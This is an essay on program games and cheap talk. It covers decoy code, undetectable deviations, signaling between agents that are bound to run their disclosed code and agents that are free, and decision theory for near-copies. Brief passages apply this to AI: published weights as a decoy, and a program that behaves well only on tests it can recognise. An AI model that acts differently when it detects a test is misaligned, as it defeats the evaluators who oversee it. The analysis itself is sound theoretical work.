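# Unverifiable code disclosure as cheap talk in program games

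## Program games and the assumption that the code shown is the code that runs

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other player's program as input and then picks an action for the player. Programs that can read each other can sustain cooperation in situations where players who choose actions directly cannot, and economists and computer scientists have studied this effect since the 1980s. Their results assume that the code a player shows is the code that runs. If nobody can check this, a player can show a cooperative program and run a different one, so the code shown is only a claim about what the player will do. Game theorists call such a claim cheap talk if making it does not reduce the speaker's payoff, it binds nobody, and the listener cannot check it.

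### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of this work starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can hold the other to a promise. The table gives one set of payoffs, with Row's listed first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Row defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

The conventional letters are T (temptation) for the 6 that a player gets by defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for the 5, P (punishment) for the 1 and S (the sucker's payoff) for the 0. Other numbers would do. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, require only that T > R > P > S, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses 5, 3, 1 and 0. The numbers 6, 5, 1 and 0 are convenient because they reduce each player's decision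 to keeping 1 or giving 5 to the other.

A player who defects by keeping the 1 gets 6 rather than 5 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Defection is therefore dominant, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. It gives each player 1, although each would get 5 if both cooperated.

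### Programs that read each other

McAfee seems to have found the solution first, in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached it independently and learned of McAfee's paper only as the article was going to press. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, recast it as a game between Turing machines, and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave it the name and definition now in use. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard rather than McAfee with the concept, and Tennenholtz with formalizing it.

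Howard wanted to make sense of Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two fully rational players in the same position should both cooperate, because they will reason in the same way and each can count on the other to make the same choice. Applied to people, this argument quickly raises questions about free will and backwards causation. Howard replaced the people with programs and let each program read the other's text. The idea came from K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (here, numerical encodings of their programs) written on their foreheads.

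Tennenholtz defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different program. Cooperation is an equilibrium when both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Howard called this program MIRROR, and later writers mostly call it CliqueBot. It is the simplest conditional cooperator, a program that cooperates only if what it reads of the other program meets some test.

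If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 5. If Row submits any other program, the texts no longer match, so Column's program defects. Row is then limited to the right-hand column of the table, getting 0 for cooperating or 1 for defecting. Since no other program earns Row more than 1, Row has no reason to change, and the same is true of Column. Row could get 6 only by defecting while Column's program cooperates, but Column's program cooperates only when Row submits the same text, and that program would cooperate too.

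A program can't recognize itself by storing a full copy of its own text, since the copy plus the instructions for comparing would be longer than the program. Howard solves this by building the program in two halves, the second of which repeats the first in quotation marks. The program checks that the other program's text begins with the quoted passage and continues with the same passage in quotation marks. An appendix contains an implementation in 37 lines of BASIC. Howard also imagined a tournament with five copies of MIRROR and five copies of a program that always defects, in which every copy meets every other copy once. With the payoffs in the table, each defector would collect 9 points, 1 from each meeting. Each MIRROR would collect 25 points, 5 from each of its four meetings with other MIRRORs and 1 from each of its five meetings with defectors.

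Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if Column submits a program that always defects, Row can do no better than to submit one too. The cooperative equilibrium is also fragile. Howard noticed that an extra space in one line makes a different program, so two players with the same intentions can end up defecting on each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call equilibria of this kind "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

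Later programs depend on how the other program behaves, not on its exact text. A proof-based program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. When two copies of such a program play each other, both searches succeed, even though the reasoning seems circular because each has to prove that the other's search succeeds. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about self-referential statements. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extended the theorem to programs with limited memory and speed. A simulation-based program runs the other program and responds to what it does. Two of these could simulate each other forever, so one design cooperates with a small probability without simulating, and otherwise copies the action the simulation returns. If that probability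 is 0.1, always defecting against this design earns 1.5 on average, compared with 5 from cooperating.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program equilibria, named after similar results about repeated games. Some program equilibrium yields any combination of payoffs that the players could reach with some choice of strategies, including randomized ones, provided that each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. The construction generalizes the identical-code program. Everyone submits the same text, which carries out the agreed strategies if all copies match. If one player's text differs, the rest punish that player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each player can secure a payoff of 1. Mutual cooperation gives both players well above that, so an equilibrium can support it. An equilibrium can also support a lopsided arrangement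 in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates one time in five, which gives Row exactly 1 and Column 5.8. The theorem does not determine which of these equilibria the players would settle on.

### Who runs the code

The discussion above refers only to "the program", but when deception is possible, that term can mean two things. The disclosed program is the code a player shows the other player. The running program is the code that chooses the player's action. A decoy is a disclosed program that differs from the running program in a way that changes the action.

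In Tennenholtz's setup, each player submits one program to a shared computer, which runs it. Tennenholtz builds on von Neumann's point from the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. The identical-code program compares the submitted files, and the computer then executes those same files, so Row cannot submit one text for comparison and another for execution.

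Even in this setup, the computer that works out which strategy each program selects need not be the authority that carries the strategies out, as Tennenholtz mentions in passing. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. If the shared computer controls the disks, its output determines whether they are opened. But if Row controls Row's own disk, Row can keep it closed even when the submitted program outputs "cooperate". The program that actually runs is then whatever operates the disk, not the one submitted to the shared computer.

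Howard approached the same condition from biology. In the green-beard effect, a gene gives its carriers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and also makes them altruistic towards others with the label. Mutants that have the label but not the altruism can exploit the carriers. Howard's programs are safe from such mutants because the label is the gene itself, so a program can look like MIRROR only if it is MIRROR. If players can show decoy code, this protection fails, because a player can show MIRROR's code while running a different program.

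How much this matters depends on who the players are. Rubinstein called the assumption that a player knows the other's algorithm "very strong", and contrasted it with the knowledge that players have in an ordinary equilibrium, which probably comes from watching a steady state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* raises the question of why anyone should expect a player with visible intentions to carry them out when the player would do better by ignoring them. On that account, conditional strategies are more convincing if the strategy is an algorithm that defines the player. That seems right for a program on a shared computer, but much less so when the program's owner also owns the machine. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on program games at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an example of the second case in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with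 Filan. In his example, a charity announces the source code that it uses to decide how much to donate to other charities. Everyone can read the announcement, but the charity runs the code on its own machine.

Suppose Row discloses the identical-code program but runs a program that always defects. Column's program compares the disclosed text with its own, finds a match and cooperates. Row gets 6 and Column gets 0. Compared with honest cooperation, Row gains 1 and Column loses 5, so the pair of identical-code programs is no longer an equilibrium. Row can exploit a proof-based or simulation-based program just by changing the decoy, for example to a program that always cooperates. The proof-based program would correctly prove that the disclosed program cooperates, and a simulation would give the same answer, because both have only the disclosed text to work on. Both would then cooperate with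 a defector. A neutral host that both players trust to run the code would restore Tennenholtz's setting. Without such a check, the problem extends well beyond this pair of programs, as Duclaux and colleagues prove in a theorem on undetectable deviations. These are changes in what a program does that leave everything the other player observes unchanged.

### Disclosed code as cheap talk

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable" communication, and disclosing code that nobody can verify has all three properties.

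Disclosure is costless in the sense used in Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996), meaning that the message does not directly affect payoffs. Writing a good program may take months, but the payoffs in the table depend only on the actions, and a player who has the text of a cooperative program can send it as easily as any other text. Disclosure is nonbinding because Row can run any program, whatever text Row sends. It is nonverifiable as long as Column sees only the disclosed text before acting. Column finds out what Row did once the payoffs arrive, but in a game played once, that is too late to change Column's action.

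Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin imagine a firm that has to place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job. If Sally prefers whichever job suits her ability, she will tell the truth about her ability, and the firm can believe her without proof. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the firm learns nothing.

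Disclosure in the Prisoner's Dilemma is like the second Sally case. The other player's cooperation is worth 5 to a player whose running program cooperates (5 instead of 0) and to one whose running program defects (6 instead of 1). Both kinds of player want the other side to see a conditional cooperator, so both will show the text of one, and the other side cannot tell from the text which kind it faces. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky 2024) gives this situation, in which a sender always wants the receiver to take the same action, as an example of a game where every equilibrium is uninformative. In an uninformative equilibrium, usually called "babbling," listeners ignore every message, so speakers may as well say anything.

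This conclusion depends on the payoffs, so it does not extend to every game. In Farrell's model, firms decide whether to enter a market with room for only one of them. Each wants to be the one that enters, but they all want to avoid a clash, and unbacked announcements help them achieve partial coordination. Disclosed code could presumably serve the same purpose in such a game, even if nobody could check it.

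### Decoys and code that is hard to read

A player who has the right program may also be unable to predict what it will do. Rubinstein describes limits of this kind that apply even to code that is disclosed honestly. No program can determine, for every opponent it might meet, whether that opponent will halt when given the program as input. One can even construct a program that no other program predicts correctly.

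Ordinary carelessness causes failures long before those limits matter. Filan took part in a tournament of programs in which many entries searched the other program for a string that meant, roughly, "I will cooperate with you", and cooperated if they found it. Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament, from around 2014, in which he thought the winning program contained the right words and defected anyway. The winner's opponents could read its real code, including the instruction to defect, but they checked the wrong part of it.

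Obscure code and decoy code call for different remedies. A reader who meets obscure code can spend more time on it, run it, or refuse to cooperate with anything they fail to understand. The identical-code program is an extreme case of such refusal. It does not analyze the other program, yet it is safe because it defects against any text that differs from its own, however well hidden the purpose of the difference. Honest code, where the disclosed text is what runs, also binds its owner even if it is hard to read, because the owner can change the behavior only by changing the text that the other player sees. It is therefore not cheap talk. If the disclosed code is a decoy, extra time and skill only help the reader understand a program that will not play the game.

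The two problems can occur together. Duclaux and colleagues say that an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can serve as a program. It is very hard to predict what a model will do from its weights alone, so even a developer who publishes them honestly has disclosed something obscure. If the developer then runs a retrained version that acts differently, the published weights are also a decoy, and better tools for reading weights would not reveal the switch.

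## The proof that unverifiable code leaves only ordinary Nash outcomes

If players can show one program and run another, the identical-code program no longer supports cooperation, because each player gains by showing it and running something else. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a better program design cannot fix this if both players can change what their programs do without the other side seeing any difference, and neither randomizes. The equilibria of the program game then give exactly the outcomes the players could reach in equilibrium by choosing actions directly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

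### The decoy game

In the decoy game, each player picks a disclosed program and a running program. The running program reads only the other player's disclosed program before it chooses an action. Payoffs depend only on the actions.

Row shows program s and runs program r, while Column shows s′ and runs r′. Row's action is r(s′), the output of r when it reads s′, and Column's action is r′(s). Column's action does not depend on r, so Row can run any other program without changing Column's action, as long as Row still shows s.

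This is why Row can get 6 instead of 5 by showing the identical-code program but running one that always defects. Column can do the same, and if both do, each gets 1.

Column can't prevent this by running a more careful program. Column's program might simulate s, search for proofs about it or compare it with a list of approved texts, but for a given s it returns a single action. Row earns 1 more by defecting, whichever action that is. Row therefore defects in every equilibrium, whatever s and r′ are, and Column does too, by the same reasoning.

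The decoy game has the same structure as an older model of communication between programs. In *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games* (Anderlini, 1995), each player submits a Turing machine, an idealized computer program, which sends a message and then chooses an action based on the other machine's message. The message a machine sends does not constrain how it acts. A disclosed program in the decoy game is such a message, written as code.

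### Transparency maps and undetectable deviations

The theorem also covers ways of hiding a change in behavior other than decoys. Duclaux and colleagues start from a finite set of programs, each of which always halts and returns an action. Each program receives a belief, a probability distribution over the programs the other player may have submitted, instead of reading the other player's program directly.

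A transparency map specifies what belief each submitted program produces in the other player. At one extreme, each player learns exactly which program the other submitted, as in Tennenholtz's original setting. At the other, every program produces the same belief, so players learn nothing about each other's programs and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action. Many realistic cases lie in between, such as an AI model that outsiders can query but whose weights they can't see.

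A player has undetectable deviations if a suitable replacement program always exists. More exactly, take any program π that Row might submit, any belief μ that Row's program might receive, and any action x. There must be a program ρ such that

- ρ produces the same belief on Column's side as π does, and
- ρ plays x when it receives μ.

The theorem states that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure equilibria of the program game are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the underlying game. ("Pure" means that nobody randomizes.) The proof is short:

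1. Take any pure equilibrium of the program game. Row submits π and plays a, and Column's program plays b. Let μ be the belief that Row's program receives.
2. Let x be an action that earns Row the most against b.
3. By assumption, Row has a replacement ρ that looks the same as π to Column's program and plays x on receiving μ.
4. If Row submits ρ, Column's program receives the same belief as before and still plays b. Column has not changed anything, so Row's program still receives μ, and it now plays x.
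5. Row's original choice was part of an equilibrium, so this switch can't raise Row's payoff. Playing a against b must therefore earn at least as much as playing x. Since x was the best action against b, a is a best action too.
6. The same argument applies to Column, so a and b form a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game.

Conversely, every Nash equilibrium (a, b) of the underlying game is also an equilibrium outcome of the program game. Row can submit a program that always plays a, and Column one that always plays b. Because these programs ignore whatever they receive, a player who submits a different program still faces the same fixed action as in the underlying game, and gains nothing.

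The proof uses only part of the definition. It requires just one replacement for the equilibrium program, which must play the best action on the one belief that the equilibrium program receives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, letting each player swap a cooperative program for a look-alike that defects is enough to make cooperation fail.

The definition also limits how much players can observe. For any program and any belief, Row needs a separate replacement for each action, and all of these must look alike to Column. Every group of programs that Column cannot tell apart must therefore contain at least as many programs as there are actions, so the number of different observations multiplied by the number of actions cannot exceed the number of programs. With eight programs and two actions, Column can make at most four different observations. Under full transparency, Column makes eight, so Row does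 not have undetectable deviations, and cooperative equilibria remain possible.

Passing this count is not enough to satisfy the definition. Suppose the eight programs form four look-alike pairs, and both programs in one pair always defect. These programs pass the count, but neither program in that pair has a look-alike that cooperates.

To apply the theorem to the decoy game, we treat each strategy, the pair (s, r), as a single program in this framework that produces a uniform distribution over all the pairs that show s. Column's program then learns exactly what Row shows and nothing about what Row runs. Whatever Column shows, Row can switch from (s, r) to a pair that shows s and runs a program that always plays x, and Column's program still receives the same belief. Both players can do this for every action, so the theorem applies. With eight programs to choose from, a player also has enough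 pairs, because the 64 pairs produce only eight different observations, and eight times two is well below 64. If players had to run what they showed, only eight pairs would remain, which is too few.

Duclaux and colleagues give black-box testing as another example. If Column learns only how Row's program behaves on a set of test inputs, Row can change the program's behavior on every other input without Column noticing. Tests deter this only if the program cannot distinguish the real interaction from a test. There is no decoy in the ordinary sense, since Column never sees any code, but Row's incentive is the same.

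The theorem does not cover populations in which some agents must run the code they disclose, or cases in which a check exposes some decoys. Duclaux and colleagues simulated partial transparency and found full cooperation only above a threshold.

### Verifying only one side

An agent is bound if it must run the program it discloses, and free if it can disclose a different one. If only one player is free, the half of the proof about that player still holds. Duclaux and colleagues state separately that in every pure equilibrium, a player with undetectable deviations plays a best response to the other player's action, whether or not the other player also has undetectable deviations.

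Suppose Row is free and Column is bound, so that everyone knows Column's disclosed program is the one that runs. Row's best response to either action is to defect, so Row defects. Column can secure at least 1 by submitting a program that always defects, and would get 0 by cooperating with a defector, so Column defects too. Column's program may contain a reliable instruction to cooperate with cooperators, but it cannot verify whether Row will cooperate.

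One-sided verification can still matter in other games, because the result does not restrict the bound player's action. For example, when two firms each choose how much to produce, one firm's verified program can commit it to a high output. The other firm's running program can read this commitment and do best by producing less. The first firm would have produced less if it had been responding to its rival's final output, so the two outputs need not be a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

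In the Prisoner's Dilemma, verifying one player's program is enough for cooperation if that program moves second and can condition on the other player's action. Column submits a program that cooperates if Row has cooperated and defects otherwise. Row reads it, knows that it will run, and moves first. Cooperating earns Row 5 and defecting earns 1, so Row cooperates. Row's code doesn't matter, because Column's program responds to Row's action itself.

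Column might be less generous. If programs can randomize, Column's program can answer cooperation with cooperation only slightly more than one time in five. Row still does a little better by cooperating than by defecting, and Column takes nearly all the gain. This comes close to the lopsided arrangement that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows, and it is credible because Row can verify Column's program.

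This arrangement fails if nobody can verify the second mover's program. Once Row has cooperated, Column gets 6 by defecting and 5 by cooperating, so Column has a reason to show the conditional program and run one that defects. Row can foresee this and defect first.

Economists have found a related limit in the theory of contracts. An owner who hires an agent to compete on the owner's behalf can write a contract that changes how the agent will behave. If rivals can see the contract, it may work as a commitment. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that contracts rivals can't see do not work as commitments, in terms of Nash outcomes, if it is common knowledge that some contract solves the usual problems between owner and agent and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort.

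Hidden contracts can have more effect when players move in sequence. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007) shows that if both players in such a game can sign hidden contracts, these can support any Nash outcome of the original game that gives both players more than they could secure on their own. This holds even under a stricter equilibrium standard that normally rules out empty threats. Mutual cooperation in the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma is not among these outcomes, because the second mover gains by defecting after the first has cooperated.

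### When players randomize

The theorem covers only pure equilibria. The following argument shows that players in the decoy game also cannot restore cooperation by randomizing over what they show and what they run. This argument is new and does not come from the work by Duclaux and colleagues.

Suppose each player independently draws a pair of programs, one to show and one to run, from a distribution that the player chooses. Consider two disclosures, s from Row and s′ from Column, that occur together with positive probability. Row's action may still be uncertain given these disclosures, because Row may combine s with several different running programs. The same is true of Column. Given s and s′, each player therefore plays a mixture of actions, and the two mixtures are independent because the draws were.

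In equilibrium, Row's mixture must be a best response to Column's. If it were not, some action x would earn Row more against Column's mixture. Row could then still show s whenever the draw includes it, but edit the running program to play x on reading s′ and behave as before on every other input. Column would see the same disclosures as often as before, so its behavior would not change. Row would earn more whenever s and s′ came up together and the same otherwise, which contradicts equilibrium. By the same argument, Column's mixture must be a best response to Row's.

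The players therefore play a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game after every pair of disclosures that occurs, and the disclosures can only affect which one they play. The overall outcome is a lottery over Nash equilibria. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, so both players always defect.

This argument assumes that Row can change how a running program responds to one input without changing how it responds to others. The definition of undetectable deviations does not guarantee this, since the replacement program may also behave differently on other inputs. The difference is harmless if the opponent never randomizes, because those other inputs never arrive. But if the opponent sometimes shows one text and sometimes another, a replacement that does better against the first might do worse against the second. This problem does not arise in the decoy game,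 because players can run any program they like.

This conclusion agrees with a known result about cheap talk. Vida and Forges (2011), in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, note that when two players know each other's payoffs, adding conversation to a game yields only outcomes in the convex hull of its Nash outcomes, which is the set of outcomes that lotteries over them can produce. The result also covers long conversations, so players gain nothing further by exchanging revised programs or answering questions about their code.

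A mediator can sometimes do better than a lottery over Nash equilibria by giving the players private advice. In the game of Chicken, each player can yield or hold firm. With the payoffs in Blume's *Correlation through Language Games* (2025), both players get 4 if both yield and 0 if both hold firm. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 5. Players who use a fair lottery to choose between the two equilibria in which only one yields average 3.5 each, and no faultless conversation gives both of them more. Suppose instead that a mediator chooses with equal probability among three outcomes: both yield, only Row yields, or only Column yields. The mediator tells each player only what that player should do. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or hold firm, so yielding gives 3 on average and holding firm gives 2.5. A player told to hold firm knows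 that the other will yield, and gets 5 by following the advice rather than 4 by yielding. Both players therefore follow the advice, and each averages about 3.67.

Blume shows that two players can reproduce this by talking openly if they sometimes fail to understand each other. If they always understood each other, they couldn't, because both would know everything that either had said. In the example, a physician and a lawyer each use professional terms that the other understands two times out of three. They use these terms to run a lottery between the two lopsided equilibria, and a player who doesn't understand the result yields. This gives the same three outcomes as the mediator, with the same probabilities. Code that its readers only sometimes understand could presumably serve the same purpose, in which case both players would benefit from its obscurity.

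Vida and Forges describe other ways around the limit for two players, including cryptography that relies on the players' limited computing power, and physical devices such as urns and envelopes. With at least four players, private conversations can replace the mediator. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) extends this result to games in which several players may deviate together, provided the total number of players is more than three times the coalition's size. None of these methods makes cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player whom a mediator advises to cooperate still gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player has heard.

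### What disclosure can still do

In games with several Nash equilibria, disclosure can help players settle on one of them. Farrell and Rabin use two tests to judge whether a statement of intent is credible. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If two colleagues want to dine together and one says "I'm off to Eatery 2", the message passes both tests, so the other has good reason to believe it. A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails both tests.

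Coordination is harder when the players prefer different equilibria. Suppose Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If they go together, each gets 2 at the preferred event and 1 at the other. Announcing their favorites doesn't settle where to go, because the announcements conflict. They can settle it with a joint lottery. In Farrell and Rabin's version, both players say "odd" or "even" at the same time, then go to the opera if the words match and to the fight if they don't. Neither player can change the odds if the other picks at random, because a match and a mismatch are then equally likely.

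Players in the decoy game can hold the same lottery with code. Each could disclose a program whose length in characters is randomly odd or even, then run another program that goes to the opera if the two disclosed lengths have the same parity and to the fight otherwise. The running program receives only the other player's text, but each player can write the parity of their own disclosed text into it. Neither player has to believe that the disclosed texts describe what will run. Once the lottery has picked an event, each player wants to go there if the other does.

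It is less clear whether talk can move players from a bad equilibrium to one they both prefer. The standard test case is a stag hunt. Farrell and Rabin's version has these payoffs, with Artemis's listed first.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt rabbits. Hunting stag is riskier. Artemis does better by hunting stag only if Calliope hunts stag with probability above 7/8.

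Artemis's statement "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, since Artemis will want to hunt stag if Calliope believes it. But Aumann, in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), objected that Artemis would want Calliope to believe it whatever Artemis plans to do. Calliope's choice of stag raises Artemis's payoff from 0 to 9 if Artemis hunts stag, and from 7 to 8 if Artemis hunts rabbits. Artemis would therefore say the same thing when planning to hunt rabbits, so an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". If Aumann is right, showing a stag-hunting program in the decoy game achieves nothing.

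Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the force of this argument but suspected, without offering a proof, that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on the stag. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona, using three versions of the game, one of which had the payoffs above multiplied by ten. When one player first sent a written message about their intended move, both chose the better equilibrium in 86% of cases. Without messages, they did so in 13% to 21%, depending on the version. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that Charness ran for comparison, 79% of the messages announced cooperation, but only about 10% of the choices were cooperative. The theorem would lead one to expect this contrast, since cooperation was already an equilibrium in the first game but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where talk had little visible effect.

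The order of decisions also matters. Farrell had suggested that Aumann's objection is compelling if the speaker chooses the action before the message, but less so if the message comes first. When Charness had senders fix their actions before writing, behavior came closer to Aumann's prediction. Aumann's objection is therefore strongest against a program owner who has already installed the running program and is deciding what to show. An owner who publishes a program before deciding whether to run it may still be swayed by the likely effect of the disclosure.

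Anderlini gives a theoretical reason to side with Farrell and Rabin, at least for programs. The result concerns games in which one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair, as 9 and 9 are in the stag hunt. Each player's intended program has a small chance of being replaced by mistake with another, drawn from a computable distribution that covers a wide enough range of programs. Anderlini shows that there is then always a message whose sender is very likely to cooperate, so the best response is to cooperate too. A player who sends this message and hunts stag gets close to 9 as the chance of error shrinks. Every equilibrium that survives must therefore give both players 9. How persuasive this is depends on the assumption about errors, since some distributions of errors leave the worse equilibrium in place.

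### Players who face a near-copy of themselves

The proof compares what Row earns from two programs while holding Column's program fixed. An agent playing against a near-copy of itself may object that this is the wrong comparison. If Row and Column reason in almost the same way, a Row who decides to run a decoy should expect Column to have decided the same. The realistic alternatives are that both are honest and get 5, or both deceive and get 1. This is Rapoport's argument for cooperation between rational players, applied to the choice of program.

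The objection can be made precise with evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the option it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen, given what that choice indicates about the world. Suppose that both players show the identical-code program, and that each either runs it (honesty) or runs a program that always defects (deception). Let c be the probability that Column makes the same choice as Row. Honesty gives Row an average of 5c, since Row gets 5 if Column is also honest and 0 otherwise. Deception gives Row an average of 6 − 5c, since Row gets 1 if Column also deceives and 6 otherwise. Honesty has the higher average if c is above 0.6, so an evidential agent can prefer honesty even if Column is far from a perfect copy.

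Functional decision theory leads to a similar result by different reasoning. An agent who follows it chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in a copy. If Column is running the same procedure, only the matching outcomes are possible, and the agent prefers 5 to 1. If Column is running a near-copy, the conclusion depends on whether the two procedures are similar enough to count as the same, and there is no agreed way to decide that.

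Causal decision theorists answer that Row's choice may be evidence about Column's running program but has no effect on it, because that program is already either honest or not by the time Row's choice could matter. Row therefore earns 1 more by deceiving, whether or not Column is honest and however closely the two players resemble each other. On this account, a Row who stays honest in order to have an honest counterpart is trying to produce evidence that Column is honest without changing whether Column is honest.

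The evidential side can point out that pairs of similar agents who reason evidentially get 5 each, while pairs of causal reasoners get 1 each. The causal side replies that the evidential reasoners were lucky to face cooperative opponents, and that each would have done even better by defecting. Philosophers have debated this for decades without settling it. The theorem is true either way, because a Nash equilibrium by definition holds the other player's strategy fixed. The dispute is over whether Nash equilibrium is the right standard for such agents.

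Even if the evidential side is right, disclosed code contributes little to the cooperation. Row's belief that Column reasons in a similar way supports the cooperation, and an unverifiable disclosure is poor evidence for that belief. Any player can show a copy of Row's program and run something else, so a perfect match is what Row should expect to see from an exploiter. The evidence of similarity has to come from somewhere else. Duclaux and colleagues mention agents who know little more about each other than that they belong to the same family of models. If that knowledge is reliable, it could support cooperation between evidential agents who never exchange code.

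## Signaling models in which some agents run the code they show

The theorem on undetectable deviations applies when both players can change what they run without the other side noticing. Some agents may lack this ability, perhaps because a host outside their control executes their code. A reader who can't tell these bound agents from free ones has to judge how likely a cooperative text is to come from each. Economists study such problems with signaling games.

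### Types, messages and beliefs

A signaling game has a sender and a receiver. The sender knows something the receiver doesn't, called the sender's type, and sends a message. The receiver sees the message, forms a belief about the type, and then chooses an action. In a program game, the type is whether an agent is bound or free, and the message is the disclosed program.

The receiver starts with a prior belief, such as the share of agents who are bound, and updates it according to how often each type sends each message. Suppose 50 of 100 agents are bound. All 50 show the identical-code program. Of the 50 free agents, 25 show it too, and the other 25 show a program that always defects. In total, 75 agents show the identical-code program and 50 of them are bound, so a receiver who sees it should put the probability that the sender is bound at 2/3.

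The usual solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each type of sender chooses the best message given how the receiver will respond, the receiver chooses the best action given its belief, and that belief follows from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule (Pawlick and Zhu 2015, *Deception by Design*). If the receiver gets a message that no type sends in equilibrium, Bayes' rule does not determine the belief, and the receiver may believe anything.

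An equilibrium is separating if each type sends a different message, so that the message reveals the type. It is pooling if all types send the same message, so the receiver keeps its prior belief. In a partly pooling equilibrium, messages shift the receiver's belief without always revealing the type, as in the example of the 100 agents.

Pawlick and Zhu apply these ideas to computer networks. A defender owns some normal machines and some honeypots, which are decoys for luring and watching attackers. The defender describes each machine as normal or as a honeypot, truthfully or not, and an attacker reads the description before attacking or withdrawing. The attacker wants to attack normal machines and avoid honeypots, while the defender wants the opposite. No separating equilibrium exists, because if the attacker believed the descriptions, the defender would gain by swapping them. In the pooling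 equilibria, the defender describes every machine in the same way, and the attacker decides based only on the share of honeypots. A small change in that share can reverse the attacker's decision. In Pawlick and Zhu's example, the attacker attacks every machine when 40% are honeypots and none when 41% are.

### How much cheap talk can convey

The attacker and the defender want opposite things, whereas Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed senders and receivers whose interests differ but may overlap. The sender knows a number that matters to both, and the receiver chooses an action. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true number.

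For example, suppose that demand for a product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. A shop wants to order exactly as much as it can sell. The forecaster who advises the shop wants it to order 10 more, and each side's loss is the square of the distance from its preferred order. The forecaster can't credibly report an exact figure, because if the shop believed it, the forecaster would add 10. But the forecaster can credibly say "low" if demand is below 30 and "high" if it is above. The shop then orders 15 or 65, the average demand in each case. When demand is exactly 30, the forecaster wants an order of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65. The forecaster therefore prefers the order of 15 when demand is below 30 and the order of 65 when it is above, so it has no reason to misreport.

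If the forecaster wants only 2 extra units, the reports can distinguish five intervals. If the forecaster wants 25 or more, the reports convey no information. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that if the players coordinate on the equilibrium with the most intervals, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

The forecaster's reports are informative because the forecaster wants a low order when demand is 20 and a high one when it is 80. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, every agent wants the other side to cooperate, so freely chosen texts convey nothing. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, prove that deciding whether a cheap-talk game has an equilibrium that helps the receiver is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient general method is known. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the answer follows directly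 from the payoffs.

This reasoning assumes that agents can change their text without changing their action, which a bound agent can't do. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* says that most theories of direct communication assume either that senders can withhold information but not lie, or that they can say anything at no cost. A population with both bound and free agents combines the two assumptions, and the reader doesn't know which applies to the agent it has met.

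### A population of bound and free agents

The following model is new. It changes the decoy game by requiring some agents to run the program they disclose. These bound agents make up a share λ of a large population, and the rest are free to run any program. Agents meet in random pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the payoffs 6, 5, 1 and 0. Each agent knows λ and its own type, but not the other agent's type. Both agents disclose a program at the same time, and then the programs they run choose their actions.

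Suppose that bound agents disclose and run the identical-code program, and that free agents disclose it but run a program that always defects. All the disclosed texts match, so agents can't tell from them who is bound. Bound agents therefore cooperate with everyone, including the free agents who defect against them.

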